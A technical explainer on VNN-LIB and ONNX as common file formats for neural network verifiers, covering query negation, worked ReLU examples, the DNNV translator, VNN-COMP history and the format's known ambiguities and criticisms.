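# VNN-LIB and ONNX: shared input formats for comparing neural network verifiers

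## What a verifier is given: a network file and a property file

A neural network verifier, often called a solver, takes a trained neural network and a property, and tries either to prove that the network has the property or to find an input for which the property fails. The trained network is a fixed function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns another list, such as one score for each kind of object the image might show. A property states that every input in a given region produces an output in a given region. In ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark problem, a network takes five measurements of the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and selects one of five advisories. The system's engineers formulated nine properties for it. The third, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language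 Challenge* (2025), is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" while the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

Testing cannot establish such a property, because the region holds far too many inputs to try. Tiny changes to an input can greatly alter a network's output, and search programs called adversarial attacks look for such changes. A successful attack refutes the property, but Brix, Müller and colleagues point out in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) that a failed attack does not prove that it holds. A verifier has to cover the whole region at once. Cordeiro and colleagues count more than a dozen programs that try to do this, including Marabou, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT.

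A comparison of neural network verifiers means little unless every program works on the same mathematical problem. If one verifier proves a property in three seconds and another gives up after an hour, the second may be slower, or it may have received a slightly larger input region or slightly different weights. In *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) argue that the lack of a common standard makes results hard to reproduce and benchmarks hard to share. Researchers therefore give every verifier the same two files: a network in the ONNX format, and a property in VNN-LIB, a small language derived from the older SMT-LIB.

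### Asking for a counterexample

Write N for the network, φ for the condition on its inputs and ψ for the condition on its outputs. The property is then

∀x : φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x))

or in words: every input that meets φ produces an output that meets ψ. The verifier, however, receives the opposite statement:

∃x : φ(x) ∧ ¬ψ(N(x))

This second formula is the query. It describes a counterexample (also called a witness), an input that meets φ and whose output violates ψ. If a counterexample exists, the correct answer is sat (satisfiable), and the property fails. If none exists, the correct answer is unsat, and the property holds. A verifier that cannot decide returns unknown.

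Negating the property loses nothing, because a formula is true in every case exactly when its negation is true in none. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) relies on this equivalence when it limits itself to questions of satisfiability. Neural network researchers adopted the convention from developers of solvers for logical formulas. It is also practical, since a sat answer can come with an input that anyone can run. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very simple example, with the function f(x) = x and the claim that its output is at least 1 whenever x is within 0.1 of 1. The negated claim has a solution at x = 0.99, which is enough to show that the original claim is false.

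VNN-LIB cannot express "for every input", so whoever writes the property must negate it by hand, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the property is that a ten-class classifier scores the correct class above all nine others throughout some region. The query must then describe a point in the region where the correct class's score is less than or equal to that of at least one other class. If the writer forgets to negate, the solver finds an input that satisfies the property and returns sat, and the reader mistakes that input for a violation.

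### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x0, x1) = ReLU(x0 − x1) + ReLU(x1 − x0)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns a number unchanged if it is positive and 0 otherwise. At most one of the two terms can be positive, so f(x0, x1) = |x0 − x1|. The input region is the box with x0 between 0.4 and 0.6 and x1 between 0 and 0.2.

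Everywhere in this box x0 is larger than x1, so the second term is 0 and f reduces to x0 − x1. Its smallest value is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, at (0.4, 0.2), and its largest is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, at (0.6, 0). Because f is continuous, it also takes every value in between, so the output range is exactly [0.2, 0.6].

To verify that the output stays below 0.5, the query is whether any point in the box gives an output of at least 0.5. The answer is sat, because the output is 0.55 at x0 = 0.55, x1 = 0. If the property is instead that the output stays below 0.7, the query is whether any point gives at least 0.7. The answer is unsat, because the output never exceeds 0.6 in the box.

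A very small change to a query can reverse the answer. "At least 0.6" is sat, with the corner (0.6, 0) as its only counterexample, while "more than 0.6" is unsat. If one verifier read the comparison as strict and another did not, they could give opposite answers and both be right, and nobody could tell from the answers alone that they had read the query differently.

The hand calculation also illustrates interval arithmetic, the simplest method that verifiers use, which passes a lower and an upper bound through the network step by step. The method gives the exact range on this box but not on a larger one. If both inputs run from 0 to 1, each difference lies between −1 and 1 and each ReLU between 0 and 1, so the method bounds the sum between 0 and 2, although |x0 − x1| never exceeds 1. For the query "at least 1.5", a verifier using only these bounds could neither rule out a counterexample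 nor find one, and would have to return unknown. Splitting the problem into two cases resolves the query. Where x0 ≥ x1, the second term is zero and the first is at most 1; where x0 < x1, the roles swap. Both cases are unsat, so the whole query is unsat. This method is called branch and bound, and the top two tools of 2021 and the top three of 2022 used it in the competition that Brix and colleagues describe. The number of cases can become very large on a network with thousands of neurons, so every comparison needs a time limit.

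### Instances, benchmarks and the competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) defines an instance as a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark as a set of related instances. Its ACAS Xu benchmark, for example, combines 45 networks and 10 property files into 186 instances. A tool scores zero on an instance if it runs out of time or returns unknown.

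The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The first was a "friendly competition" without a winner, and teams ran their tools on their own hardware. Since 2021 the organisers have required ONNX and VNN-LIB files and have run all the tools themselves on rented cloud machines of roughly equal price. Eleven teams entered in 2026, and Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with a total of 3,618 instances.

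### Soundness

A verifier is sound if it never answers unsat when a counterexample exists. Some papers use a stricter definition. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound algorithm's counterexamples to be genuine, and calls an algorithm complete only if it finds a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. The first definition of soundness is more useful for comparisons because a false unsat is much harder to detect than a false sat. Running the network on the supposed counterexample exposes a false sat, except in borderline cases where rounding matters, but unsat is a claim about infinitely many points, which no single run can confirm.

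SobolBox, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, can return unsat even when a violation exists. It evaluates the network at many points spread over the box, refines the search around the highest and lowest outputs, and returns unsat if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. That range may be narrower than the true range, but never wider. A program that only sampled the box of f might find outputs up to 0.598 and wrongly return unsat for "at least 0.599". SobolBox's developer describes its unsat answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

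Most benchmarks don't include the correct answers. The usual safeguard, according to *SoundnessBench* (2024), is to compare the answers of different verifiers. Some verifiers output a proof that a separate program can check, but this only works for particular tools. *SoundnessBench* supplies networks with deliberately planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. The α,β-CROWN team proposed such a benchmark for the 2025 competition. Every instance in it is sat, so an unsat answer likely indicates a bug, as *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes.

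Both safeguards depend on the tools interpreting the network and property files in the same way. A verifier with a correct algorithm can still give a wrong answer, just as one with a faulty algorithm can, if it misreads a bound in the property file or a step of the network.

### The network file: ONNX

Developers use ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) to move trained models between machine learning frameworks. The ONNX specification describes a model file as a graph plus some information about it. The graph is a list of nodes without cycles, and each node applies one operator, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU. Names connect the output of one node to the input of the next. The file also stores the trained weights as named arrays. For f, the graph could consist of a matrix multiplication with the weights 1, −1, −1 and 1, a ReLU, and a second multiplication that adds the two results,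 or it could consist of two subtractions, two ReLUs and an addition. Both files represent the same function, but a verifier may accept only one of them, since tools support different operators. A node contains only its operator's name. The definition is in ONNX's documentation, which changes over time, so each model file records an opset, the version number of the operator collection it uses. According to ONNX's *API Reference*, this number goes up whenever the developers add, remove or modify an operator. It is 28 in release 1.23.0.

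### The ancestor of the property file: SMT-LIB

SMT, or satisfiability modulo theories, is the study of programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true when its symbols have a fixed meaning, for instance when "+" and "<" are the ordinary operations on real numbers. SMT-LIB is an international initiative that has worked since 2003 on common input and output languages for these programs and on a shared library of test problems. Barrett and colleagues count more than 400,000 problems in the library, and most SMT solvers accept the language. Its syntax resembles that of the programming language LISP, with everything in brackets and the operator first. A file declares some variables, asserts some formulas about them and asks for a check, and the solver returns sat, unsat or unknown. One example in the standard asserts x > y, y > z and z > x over the integers, which is unsat but becomes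 sat if the third assertion is removed.

The query about f fits into such a file without difficulty:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const x0 Real)
(declare-const x1 Real)
(define-fun relu ((z Real)) Real (ite (>= z 0.0) z 0.0))
(assert (and (<= 0.4 x0) (<= x0 0.6)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 x1) (<= x1 0.2)))
(assert (>= (+ (relu (- x0 x1)) (relu (- x1 x0))) 0.5))
(check-sat)
```

The first line selects linear arithmetic over the real numbers, and "ite" means if-then-else. The two assertions in the middle define the box. The network is also included, in the definition of ReLU and the last assertion. The problem is therefore fully specified, and a solver that followed the standard would return sat, or unsat if 0.5 were replaced with 0.7.

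### Why the network stays outside the property file

A VNN-LIB file contains the box and the bound on the output. It names the network's inputs and outputs, but the function connecting them is in the ONNX file, so the property file alone is not a complete problem. (Demarchi and colleagues use "VNN-LIB" for both files together; in the competition the name means only the property language.) For example, "output at least 0.5" on the same box is sat for f but unsat for a network that computes half of f, whose outputs run from 0.1 to 0.3.

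*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) justifies keeping the network and the property in separate files by the wish to verify the same network file that will be deployed. If the network were first rewritten as a formula, the proof would apply to the formula, and an error in the rewriting would go unnoticed. Separate files are also more practical. The largest image classifier in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, which would be unwieldy to write out in nested brackets. One network file can also be used with any number of properties; the TinyImageNet benchmark uses a single network with 200 property files.

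How far a proof applies to the deployed system depends on what that system runs. If it runs the ONNX file, the verifier and the system at least start from the same file. Often, though, developers train a network in a framework such as PyTorch and export it to ONNX so that a verifier can read it. The proof is then about the exported copy, as Cordeiro and colleagues stress. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, describes this as the normal situation, with most verifiers reading exported files and interpreting the operators outside the training framework.

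Keeping the network and the property in separate files also creates a problem that SMT-LIB does not have. The SMT-LIB standard fixes the meaning of an SMT-LIB file, but the meaning of a VNN-LIB query also depends on ONNX. ONNX keeps changing and, as Roy and colleagues observe, has no formal semantics, that is, no mathematical definition of what each graph computes. Two verifiers can therefore load identical files and solve different problems.

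## DNNV: translating between the formats of individual tools

Before 2021, two verifiers could rarely load the same files, because most research groups had invented an input format for their own program. A benchmark usually stayed in the format of the tool it was built for. In *DNNV*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) presented a program that translated between these formats, so that users could run 13 verifiers from one network file and one property file.

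### One format per tool

The ACAS Xu benchmark was introduced for the verifier Reluplex, which read networks from .nnet files. According to its documentation on GitHub, the format was created in 2016 for the same aircraft networks. A .nnet file is a plain text file that lists the number and sizes of the layers, the minimum and maximum of each input, some values for normalising inputs and outputs, and then the weights, layer by layer. The format covers only fully connected ReLU networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. It has no field for the property to be verified, so Reluplex's users had to write the property into the program's source code, and each ACAS Xu property had its own version of Reluplex.

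Planet, another early verifier, read RLV files, which held the network and the property together. MIPVerify users built both in the programming language Julia. The table combines two surveys by Shriver and colleagues, one of input formats and one of the number of ONNX operators each tool supported.

| Verifier | Network format | Property format | ONNX operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | Reluplex's .nnet | source code | – |
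| Planet, BaB, BaBSB | RLV | RLV | – |
| MIPVerify | Julia code | Julia code | – |
| Neurify | Neurify's .nnet | source code | – |
| ERAN (DeepZono, DeepPoly, RefineZono, RefinePoly) | ONNX or two formats of its own | ERAN's Python interface | 22 |
| nnenum | ONNX | nnenum's Python interface | 15 |
| Marabou | ONNX or Reluplex's .nnet | Marabou's Python interface | 12 |
| VeriNet | ONNX or Neurify's .nnet | VeriNet's Python interface | 12 |

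Seven of the 13 verifiers already accepted ONNX, but they supported different subsets of it. DNNV supported 31 operators, 40% more than ERAN. Only closely related tools shared a format for properties.

### What a comparison cost

Anyone who wanted to compare these tools first had to write converters. oval-group's *PLNN verification* is the code behind a 2017 comparison of Reluplex, Planet and two other methods. It includes one script that converts the ACAS Xu networks from .nnet to RLV and another that converts a collision-detection benchmark from RLV to .nnet. The group also needed a modified copy of Reluplex for experiments that the original did not cover.

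In an undated early draft of *DNNV*, Shriver, Xu and colleagues ran five verifiers on 12 networks that recognise handwritten digits. With DNNV they needed 12 network files and 20 property files. They estimate that without it they would have needed 60 network specifications and at least 500 property specifications. Some benchmarks had been used with only one verifier. Neurify's self-driving benchmark, for example, has 200 properties for a network of 10,276 neurons, and Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer report that its format had prevented its use with any other verifier.

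A conversion could also change the problem. A .nnet network expects each input to be normalised by subtracting a mean and dividing by a range, and the file stores both values. The first ACAS Xu property, however, uses physical units. It requires that the score for "clear of conflict" not exceed 1,500 when the intruder is slow and at least 55,947.69 feet away and the aircraft itself is fast. Suppose the mean distance is 20,000 feet and the range is 60,000. A distance of 56,000 feet then enters the network as 0.6. If a converter copies the weights but drops the mean and range, the verifier will examine the network at inputs around 56,000, far outside the values it was trained on. The same problem affects the limit of 1,500, because the network's raw outputs are normalised too.

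The format also has no entry for activation functions, so anyone writing a reader must know that a ReLU follows every layer except the last. One version of the .nnet reader in the OCaml package *caisar*, the code of a later verification platform, appears to add a ReLU after every layer, while another version omits it after the last. An extra ReLU at the end would turn every negative score into 0, so the property "this score is never negative" would hold for any network.

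Other assumptions were built into the verifiers. MIPVerify assumed that all inputs lie between 0 and 1. The properties in the draft allowed each pixel to change by 0.008, so a black pixel, with value 0, could fall to −0.008. DNNV therefore rejected all 120 combinations of network and property for MIPVerify.

### From a property to an answer

A DNNV user supplies an ONNX network, a property and the name of a verifier. The property is in DNNP, a small language embedded in Python. For the network f from the previous section, the property that the output stays below 0.5 on the smaller box would look roughly like this:

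```
from dnnv.properties import *
import numpy as np

N = Network("N")
lower = np.array([0.4, 0.0])
upper = np.array([0.6, 0.2])

Forall(x_, Implies(lower <= x_ <= upper, N(x_)[0] < 0.5))
```

The last line states what should hold for every input, and DNNV negates it, which removes one of the easiest mistakes to make in VNN-LIB. A DNNP file can also import other Python code, for instance to load an image from the training data and prepare it exactly as the developers did in training. However, the property then depends on that code and data as well as on the file.

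DNNV reads the network as a graph of operations and simplifies it. It then reduces the property to a form that the chosen verifier accepts, translates the network and property into that verifier's format, and runs the verifier. It converts the result into sat, unsat, unknown or error. If the result is sat, DNNV runs the network on the counterexample to confirm that it violates the property.

### Folding a layer away

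Many image networks contain batch normalisation, a step that shifts and rescales values with statistics collected during training. Neurify and Marabou did not support it. The statistics are constant after training, so DNNV can merge the step into the layer before it.

Let the preceding layer compute z = wx + b, and let batch normalisation compute

y = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the stored mean and spread, and γ and β are learned constants. Substituting the first formula into the second gives a single layer with the weight γw/σ and the bias γ(b − μ)/σ + β. With w = 2, b = 1, μ = 3, σ = 2, γ = 4 and β = 5, the new layer is y = 4x + 1. For x = 2, the original network computes z = 5 and then y = 4 · (5 − 3)/2 + 5 = 9, and the new layer gives 4 · 2 + 1 = 9 as well.

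The two versions are equal in exact arithmetic. On a computer they round at different points, so their outputs can differ in the last digits. This matters only if an output lies almost exactly on the property's limit.

Shriver and colleagues describe six more simplifications. For example, DNNV removes operators that do nothing and merges a matrix multiplication with the addition that follows it. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dnnv*, version 0.6.0 added an optional replacement for max pooling, which picks the largest of several values. A verifier that supports only ReLU can handle the replacement, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

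### Reducing a property

Some verifiers accepted only one kind of property. MIPVerify, for instance, checked local robustness, meaning that the network assigns the same class to every input near a given one. DNNV can convert many other properties into local robustness properties by adding layers to the end of the network.

Shriver and colleagues use a classifier of clothing images as their example. Whenever it labels an image a coat, its score for "pullover" should be no lower than its score for "sneaker". With only these three classes, and scores c, p and s, a counterexample has to meet three conditions:

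p − c ≤ 0,  s − c ≤ 0,  p − s < 0

The first two make "coat" the winning class, and the third breaks the rule. DNNV adds two layers that compute how far an output is from meeting all three:

v = ReLU(p − c) + ReLU(s − c) + ReLU(p − s + δ)

Here δ is a tiny positive number that replaces the strict "<" with "≤". The sum v is 0 exactly when all the conditions hold:

| c | p | s | v | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
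| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | counterexample |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 + δ | coat, and the rule holds |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 | not a coat, so the rule does not apply |

The extended network has a second output that is always 0. The property is now that the first output is always larger than the second, which a robustness verifier can treat as a two-class problem. If the negated property contains an "or", DNNV creates a separate problem for each alternative, and the original property holds only if all of them do.

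No δ is small enough to make the two inequalities equivalent over the real numbers, because there is always another real number between any two. Shriver and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on computer arithmetic, in which there is a largest representable number below any given value. A small gap remains for a verifier that reasons about real numbers. The query "output more than 0.6" becomes "output at least the next representable number above 0.6", which is about 0.00000006 higher in 32-bit arithmetic. If a network's largest output fell inside that gap, the original query would be sat and the reduced one unsat.

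### How many more benchmarks the verifiers could run

Shriver and colleagues collected 19 benchmarks from the literature and checked which of the 13 verifiers could run each one. They excluded 24 of the 247 verifier-benchmark pairs because the verifier could not handle the network's activation functions. Of the remaining 223, 68 (30%) worked without DNNV and 166 (74%) worked with it. With DNNV, Planet could run 16 benchmarks instead of 5, and nnenum could run 13 instead of 1.

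These figures measure only whether a verifier can start on a benchmark, not whether it can solve it. In the early draft's experiment, Planet accepted all 120 problems but finished none within the one-hour limit. DNNV still could not handle the collision-detection benchmark because its input format, ONNX, could not express how the benchmark's network applies max pooling.

### Two rival formats

While Shriver and colleagues were building a translator, *SOCRATES* (Pham, Li and Sun, 2020) proposed a single format for all tools. It put the network, the property and the choice of analysis method into one file in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Pham and colleagues considered ONNX but thought it lacked features that analysis requires. Their property language could compare two inputs, so it could express fairness rules such as "two people who differ only in gender receive the same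 label". They also converted published benchmarks into a collection of 12,347 tasks, although 10,000 of them use the same digit-recognition network.

Shriver and colleagues had two objections to SOCRATES. Storing the network and property in the same file wastes space when many properties concern the same network. A new format also requires a new converter for every machine learning framework, whereas most frameworks can already export ONNX. The storage objection is weaker than it looks, because a SOCRATES file can refer to weights stored elsewhere. The converter objection is more serious, because each new converter can introduce changes to the network.

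Like DNNV, VNN-LIB used ONNX, but its draft at the time allowed only 17 operators, and its properties could refer to only one flat list of inputs and one of outputs. Shriver and colleagues therefore considered ONNX with DNNP the most expressive and accessible combination available. However, DNNP properties may contain arbitrary Python, so a verifier written in C++ or Julia cannot easily read them without DNNV to translate them.

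### Translation layer or common standard

With a translation layer, the people who write verifiers have to do almost nothing. DNNV's developers wrote the code that connects it to the 13 tools, which takes up about 2,000 of the program's 8,400 lines and ranges from 89 lines for BaB to 437 for Planet. But they must also keep up with every change in every tool. With a common standard, the verifier teams do this work instead, and each has to make sure its tool reads the shared files correctly. Ready-made parsers can reduce that work, and VNN-LIB released them in C++ and Python along with version 2.0 of the language.

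Translation can also make the translator, rather than the verifier, responsible for a wrong answer. DNNV 0.5.0 fixed a bug in the negation of comparisons between lists of numbers. Suppose a property requires two outputs to be at most 1. Its negation is that at least one of them exceeds 1. If a translator required both to exceed 1, it would miss the output (2, 0), and a correct verifier could return unsat for a property that fails. DNNV's check of counterexamples would not catch this error, because an unsat answer comes without a counterexample.

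Comparing the answers of several verifiers may not reveal an error in DNNV. If the error is in a step that DNNV performs for all of them, they will all receive the same wrong problem and may well agree. Under a common standard, teams that write their own parsers are likely to make different mistakes, which can show up as disagreements between their verifiers. Teams that share a parser lose part of this protection.

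Translation can also distort timings. It adds a few seconds per problem, according to the early draft, while Neurify took about five seconds on average to prove a property. A fair speed comparison therefore has to count translation time separately.

### What became of DNNV

The competition chose VNN-LIB in 2021, and DNNV adapted to it. By its June 2021 release, DNNV could read VNN-LIB files as well as DNNP (*dlshriver/DNNV*, 2021). The latest version on PyPI is still 0.6.0 (*Deep Neural Network Verification*), which Snyk dates to August 2022 (*dnnv*). It requires a Python version older than 3.10.

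Shriver also wrote *vnnlib*, a Python package that reads VNN-LIB files and can replace the competition's example parser. According to PyPI's *VNN-LIB Python* page, release 0.0.1 reads VNN-LIB 1.0, and the 1.0 releases read VNN-LIB 2.0.

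## VNN-LIB 1.0: a small language without a written grammar

VNN-LIB comes from Armando Tacchella and Stefano Demarchi at the University of Genoa and Luca Pulina and Dario Guidotti at the University of Sassari, both in Italy. They wanted neural network verification to have the common language, public problem library and competition that other fields of automated reasoning already had. Demarchi and colleagues name SMT-LIB and TPTP, a problem library for theorem provers, among their inspirations. Their paper on the language appeared in 2023, two years after the competition began using a preliminary version. In the meantime, verifier teams had to work from a draft, the competition's files and some example code.

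### How the competition came to require it

The first competition, in 2020, had no standard file format. Eight teams worked on five benchmarks, and one aim was to find out what the field could standardise. nnenum's developer, for example, kept the networks and benchmark scripts in a separate branch of the tool's repository, according to its GitHub page. An outsider who wanted to know exactly which property nnenum had checked would have had to read those scripts.

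*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes the change. The organisers settled the rules in March 2021, and twelve teams submitted tools by the end of June. Each team had to supply a script that accepted an ONNX file, a VNN-LIB file and a time limit. Some teams, including those behind nnenum and the Julia toolbox NeuralVerification.jl, wrote their first VNN-LIB reader for the competition.

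The 2023 paper also presented CoCoNet, a graphical program for people who do not want to learn the language. The user assembles a network from blocks or imports one, enters bounds in a form, and saves an ONNX file and a property file. CoCoNet can also check whether a network uses only the operators that the standard allows. The standard did not yet cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, although the competition had used them in 2021 and 2022.

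### A complete file

This is a VNN-LIB 1.0 file for the network f, with the query "output at least 0.5" on the box from the first section:

```
; Is there a point in the box with an output of at least 0.5?
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

(assert (and (>= X_0 0.4) (<= X_0 0.6)))
(assert (and (>= X_1 0.0) (<= X_1 0.2)))

(assert (>= Y_0 0.5))
```

A semicolon starts a comment, which the verifier ignores. Each "declare-const" line declares a number whose value is fixed but unknown, and "Real" gives its type. By convention, names beginning with X stand for the network's inputs and names beginning with Y for its outputs, and nothing else in the file connects the three names to the network.

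The number after the underscore is a position, counted from 0. Networks often take a grid of numbers, which the file has to flatten into a list. The usual order goes row by row, so for an image with two rows and three columns, X_0 to X_2 are the top row and X_3 to X_5 are the bottom row.

As in SMT-LIB, "(>= X_0 0.4)" means X_0 ≥ 0.4, and "and" means that both comparisons inside its brackets must hold. Separate assertions must also hold together, so splitting each "and" line into two assertions would not change the query. The last line describes the forbidden output. The competition's script starts the check, so the file needs no command for it.

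### Robustness as a disjunction

Suppose a classifier gives three scores, Y_0, Y_1 and Y_2, and class 0 is correct throughout some input box. A counterexample is a point where class 1 or class 2 scores at least as high as class 0. After the declarations and the input bounds, the file ends with:

```
(assert (or
    (and (>= Y_1 Y_0))
    (and (>= Y_2 Y_0))
))
```

The "or" is essential because two separate assertions would require both wrong classes to score at least as high as the correct one. The scores (1, 2, 0) would then not count as a counterexample, even though the classifier chose class 1.

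Negation can also turn a simple property into a disjunction. Demarchi and colleagues use a cruise-control network whose suggested acceleration should stay between −3 and 1. A competition file for this property must describe an acceleration below −3 or above 1.

### Why the format suits bound propagation

The competition's files use only a small part of SMT-LIB. A file generally describes one or more alternatives, each consisting of a box of inputs and some linear inequalities on the outputs (a disjunction of conjunctions). Bak and colleagues allowed simple disjunctions over both inputs and outputs, so a file could cover several boxes at once.

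Most leading tools propagate bounds through the network, so they can use a query of this form almost directly. The box supplies the lower and upper bound of each input. For the condition Y_1 ≥ Y_0, the tool computes bounds on the difference Y_0 − Y_1. Suppose it finds that this difference lies between 0.3 and 1.2 over the whole box, and that Y_0 − Y_2 lies between −0.1 and 0.8. Y_1 is then always less than Y_0, so the tool discards that alternative. Y_2 could still reach Y_0, so the tool splits the problem further and continues with class 2 alone. If it eliminates every alternative, the answer is unsat.

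Some benchmarks need more alternatives. A robustness query with three input boxes and nine wrong classes splits into 27 problems. In the competition's database benchmark, a network predicts where a key is stored, and each interval of keys has its own interval of permitted positions. Each pair of intervals adds two alternatives, one where the predicted position is too low and one where it is too high.

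*TorchVNNLIB*, a blog post about a program that converts VNN-LIB files to a faster binary format, indicates how regular the files are. About 58% of the 2024 competition's properties had simple input bounds and a plain list of output constraints, and another 24% or so had simple input bounds and a disjunction over the outputs. Five layouts covered about 97% of the files.

Restricting variables to the network's direct inputs and outputs makes some properties harder to express. For example, to check whether f(a + b, a − b) can exceed some limit for positive a and b, the writer could declare a and b in an SMT-LIB file but has to eliminate them by hand in VNN-LIB 1.0. This gives the conditions X_0 + X_1 > 0 and X_0 − X_1 > 0, which no longer form a box, so many tools cannot use them directly.

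### Parsers in place of a grammar

VNN-LIB 1.0 had no grammar, the list of rules that determines which texts belong to a language. Instead, Stanley Bak, an organiser of the competition and the developer of nnenum, wrote an example parser. Brix and colleagues wanted the competition to promote it because many teams were spending time on their own parsers.

In practice, Bak's parser came to define the language. David Shriver measures his package *vnnlib* against that parser rather than a written standard, saying it reads a superset of what the parser supported. The wider coverage made his package slower on some large files. Shriver wrote on PyPI that he hoped to have a stable release in time for the benchmark phase of the 2023 competition. VNN-COMP's website still recommended the package to entrants in 2025.

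If one parser reads a superset of another's language, some files load only in the first. A benchmark author who tested only with Shriver's package could therefore have submitted a file that other tools rejected. Roy and colleagues report that solvers implemented "mutually incompatible variants" of VNN-LIB. The table lists some conflicts between published descriptions, examples and parsers.

| Notation | Where it occurs | Conflict |
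|---|---|---|
| X0 and Y0 | example by Roy and colleagues | the text patterns in *TorchVNNLIB* require an underscore, as in X_0 |
| X_0-1 for row 0, column 1 | recommended by Demarchi and colleagues | the same patterns allow only one number after the underscore |
| -0.5 | sample file in *TorchVNNLIB* | strict SMT-LIB writes (- 0.5) |
| ite (if-then-else) | DNNV's parser, since June 2021, according to *dlshriver/DNNV* | outside the simple form that most competition files use |

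TorchVNNLIB has a slower, general parser for files that its patterns do not match, so it may still be able to read these notations. A tool that relied on patterns alone would reject them, and even a file's layout can matter to such a tool. The detection code in the blog post checks for lines that begin with "(assert (or (and", but one of the post's examples puts comparisons directly inside the "or". The program's author reports that it converted all of the 2024 properties, so another step presumably handles such cases.

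It is worse for two tools to accept the same file and interpret it differently than for one to reject it, since a rejection at least produces an error message. Demarchi and colleagues say that flattened positions follow row-major order (row by row), but their formula numbers them column by column. In the image with two rows and three columns, X_1 is the second pixel of the top row according to the text and the first pixel of the bottom row according to the formula. A tool that followed the formula would attach most of the bounds to the wrong pixels and test robustness around a scrambled image.

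The format was open to misreading even on whether a file describes a counterexample or the property to be proved. Under the competition's rule, which Bak and colleagues state explicitly, it describes a counterexample. Demarchi and colleagues instead present the constraints as what should hold, and *TorchVNNLIB* explains the sample file the same way, as a claim about all inputs in the box. The outputs of f on its box run from 0.2 to 0.6. If the last line of the file for f is "Y_0 at least 0.1", the competition's answer is sat, meaning that the property fails, but someone who reads the line as a claim to prove will conclude that the property holds. With "at least 0.7" the two verdicts are reversed. With "at least 0.5" both readers report a failure, so a test on that file alone would not reveal the disagreement.

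Developers whose tools write VNN-LIB files faced the same uncertainty. According to OCaml's package page, version 0.2 of the caisar platform, released in June 2023, added output in the VNN-LIB format "as supported by" nnenum and α,β-CROWN. A test log on the code server of Frama-C, a program-analysis project, shows a separate VNN-LIB driver for PyRAT. That driver may exist only because the tools are started differently, but "as supported by" suggests that caisar's developers did not regard the format as fixed.

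Nobody knows how many wrong answers came from misread files. In 2021 the organisers counted 58 results from five tools as incorrect, and Bak and colleagues left the search for their causes to a follow-up study. A misread property could have caused some of them, but so could rounding, a misread network or a faulty algorithm.

### Criticisms of version 1.0

Cordeiro et al. and Roy et al. both complain that the language has no formal syntax, no formal semantics and no way to refer to more than one network. Roy et al. add that it has no type system.

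VNN-LIB borrows its syntax from SMT-LIB, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe it as a subset of SMT-LIB's linear arithmetic over the real numbers. But nobody had defined the subset, and a VNN-LIB file containing "-0.5" is not strictly valid SMT-LIB.

SMT-LIB's semantics helps even less, because it gives no special meaning to the letters X and Y. If an SMT solver received the file for f with 0.7 in the last line, it could set Y_0 to 0.7, choose any point in the box and return sat, although the correct answer for f is unsat. Roy and colleagues argue that without a definition of the query that the two files jointly express, nobody can prove that a verifier answers it correctly or that a program which rewrites queries preserves their meaning. The lack of a definition also hinders work on proofs that a separate program can check.

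The missing types matter because the file declares every variable as "Real", while networks usually run on numbers of limited precision. For f, the query "output at least 0.6" is sat over the real numbers only because of the corner (0.6, 0). But 0.6 has no exact 32-bit representation, and the nearest 32-bit number is slightly larger. If a verifier allows only 32-bit inputs but treats the bounds as exact decimals, that number lies just outside the box. The largest input it can use is then about 0.59999996, so the output falls short of 0.6 and the answer is unsat. If the verifier also rounds the bounds in the file to 32 bits, the answer is sat again. VNN-LIB 1.0 has no way to specify which of these is meant, so the teams made their own choices. In 2021, Debona calculated with 32-bit numbers, four other tools used 64-bit numbers, and several could use either, depending on the network.

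A 1.0 file can describe only one input and one output of one network. It therefore cannot express that a compressed network agrees with the original, or that one network treats two similar applicants alike. Benchmark authors worked around this by merging several networks into one ONNX file, so the verified file was no longer the deployed one. The format also cannot express properties of neurons inside the network.

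Cordeiro and colleagues also object to the length of the files. A robustness query needs one declaration and two bounds for each input. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 inputs, that takes more than 2,300 lines, although the mathematical statement fits on one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would need more than 450,000 lines. *TorchVNNLIB* reports that parsing a typical property takes about 152 milliseconds, while loading the converted version takes 1.4 milliseconds, a difference that adds up over thousands of runs.

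### The case for a simple format

Version 1.0 quickly got the field to share files. The twelve teams of 2021 had about three months between the final rules and the deadline, and their research groups had used Python, Julia, MATLAB and other languages. A programmer can write a reader for the most common layout in an afternoon, since it only has to recognise bounds on inputs and comparisons between outputs. *TorchVNNLIB* rejects general SMT-LIB parsers as slow and awkward for this purpose. The format has also spread beyond the competition. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* shows MATLAB users how to verify all of the competition's ACAS Xu properties.

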